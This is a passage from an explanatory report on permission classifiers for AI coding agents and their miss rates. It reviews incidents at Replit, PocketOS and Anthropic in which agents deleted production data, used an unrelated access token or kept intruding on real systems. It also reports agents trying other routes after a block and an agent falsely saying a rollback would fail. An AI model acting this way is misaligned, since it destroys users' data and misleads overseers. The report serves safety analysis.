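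The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

OpenAI's Auto-review examines only actions that would leave a sandbox. In an illustrative count of 10,000 actions within the company, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

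The miss rates come from quite different tests:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 17% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| The human testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86% |
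| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the closest to real use, but it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

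In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In a similar case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it began deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems also missed some overreach when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

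When an agent is blocked, it often tries another way to reach the same goal. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude Code tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, whereas JevAct and ECLoop eventually let through an action that the agent keeps proposing.

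Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions may differ from sessions in general. Users also chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in people and tasks. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

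### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the programming platform Replit when it deleted a live database, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned no results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation afterward and may produce one that is plausible but wrong. The agent's false claim that a rollback would not work is better documented, since Lemkin later found that it did. If he had trusted the agent, he might have given up data that he could restore.

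The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production (live) data, which "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Separating the databases is the most direct remedy because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction or mistakes which environment it is in.

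### PocketOS, April 2026

An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which took nine seconds.

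The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation calls for the same caution as in the Replit case, though the guess fits the task the agent was doing. A simulation based on the same guess would have predicted no harm to customers. Looking up which environment used the volume would have been an easy way to check.

Several checks were missing or failed. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower access. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that it did, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He added that a deletion through Railway's website could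 be undone for 48 hours, while one through the API, which the agent had used, took effect immediately.

Crane believed that the volume's backups were gone too and restored a three-month-old copy. His customers spent the Saturday serving renters without records of recent bookings. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, as Tom's Hardware confirmed from Crane's post. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. Such a delay does not prevent the disruption, which lasted 30 hours according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

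In both cases, people wrongly believed for a time that the loss was permanent. A gate that sorts actions into reversible and irreversible depends on knowing whether their effects can be undone, and even Railway took more than a day to find that out.

### "This is only a test environment"

The people running a test can lead an agent to believe that its mistakes will do no harm. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into fictional systems, and they were told in their instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests had left the environment connected to the internet.

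The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. When signs appeared that the targets were real, one model recognized that it had reached a real company and continued. Another considered the possibility but went back to believing that everything was simulated. The third concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after gaining access. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

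A gate that allowed any action inside the test environment would have allowed these too, since it would have relied on the same false statement. The missing check was outside the agent, since nobody had verified before the tests that the environment was closed, and nobody was monitoring the logs closely enough to notice. Full recovery was impossible, because the models had already obtained credentials and private data. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs, notified the organizations, and announced more monitoring and stricter checks on the companies it works with.

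### Why incident reports cannot give rates

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub. They left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm. The rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not caused known harm.

Among reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly unrecoverable. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a fallback that relies on the agent to ask for help would not have been triggered. In 77 of the 290 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not shell commands that could do the same thing.

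These percentages cover only reported mistakes. A user who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so unrecoverable losses probably make up a smaller share of all mistakes than of reported ones. Some serious losses also get almost no attention. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post by johanstivenrengifo on Railway's support forum, has no replies. In it, the user describes asking an agent to analyze a connection error and finding that it had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups.

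Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many actions went well. If agents changed files a billion times in that period and people reported every harmful change, 158 incidents would mean about one harmful change in 6 million. If agents made 100 million changes and people reported only one harmful change in a thousand, the same 158 reports would mean about one in 630. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about OpenAI's Codex likewise do not show which is safer, because nobody knows how much people used each one.

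Anthropic could calculate a rate for its July incidents because it searched its own logs. It found six runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from tests of models without their usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions until the search found them, so a collection of public reports would have included neither case.

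Incident reports are even less informative about how often gates succeed. When a gate stops a harmful deletion, no data is lost and the owner may never learn of the danger. A false block is just as unlikely to appear in a report, since the only result may be that a directory stays in place.
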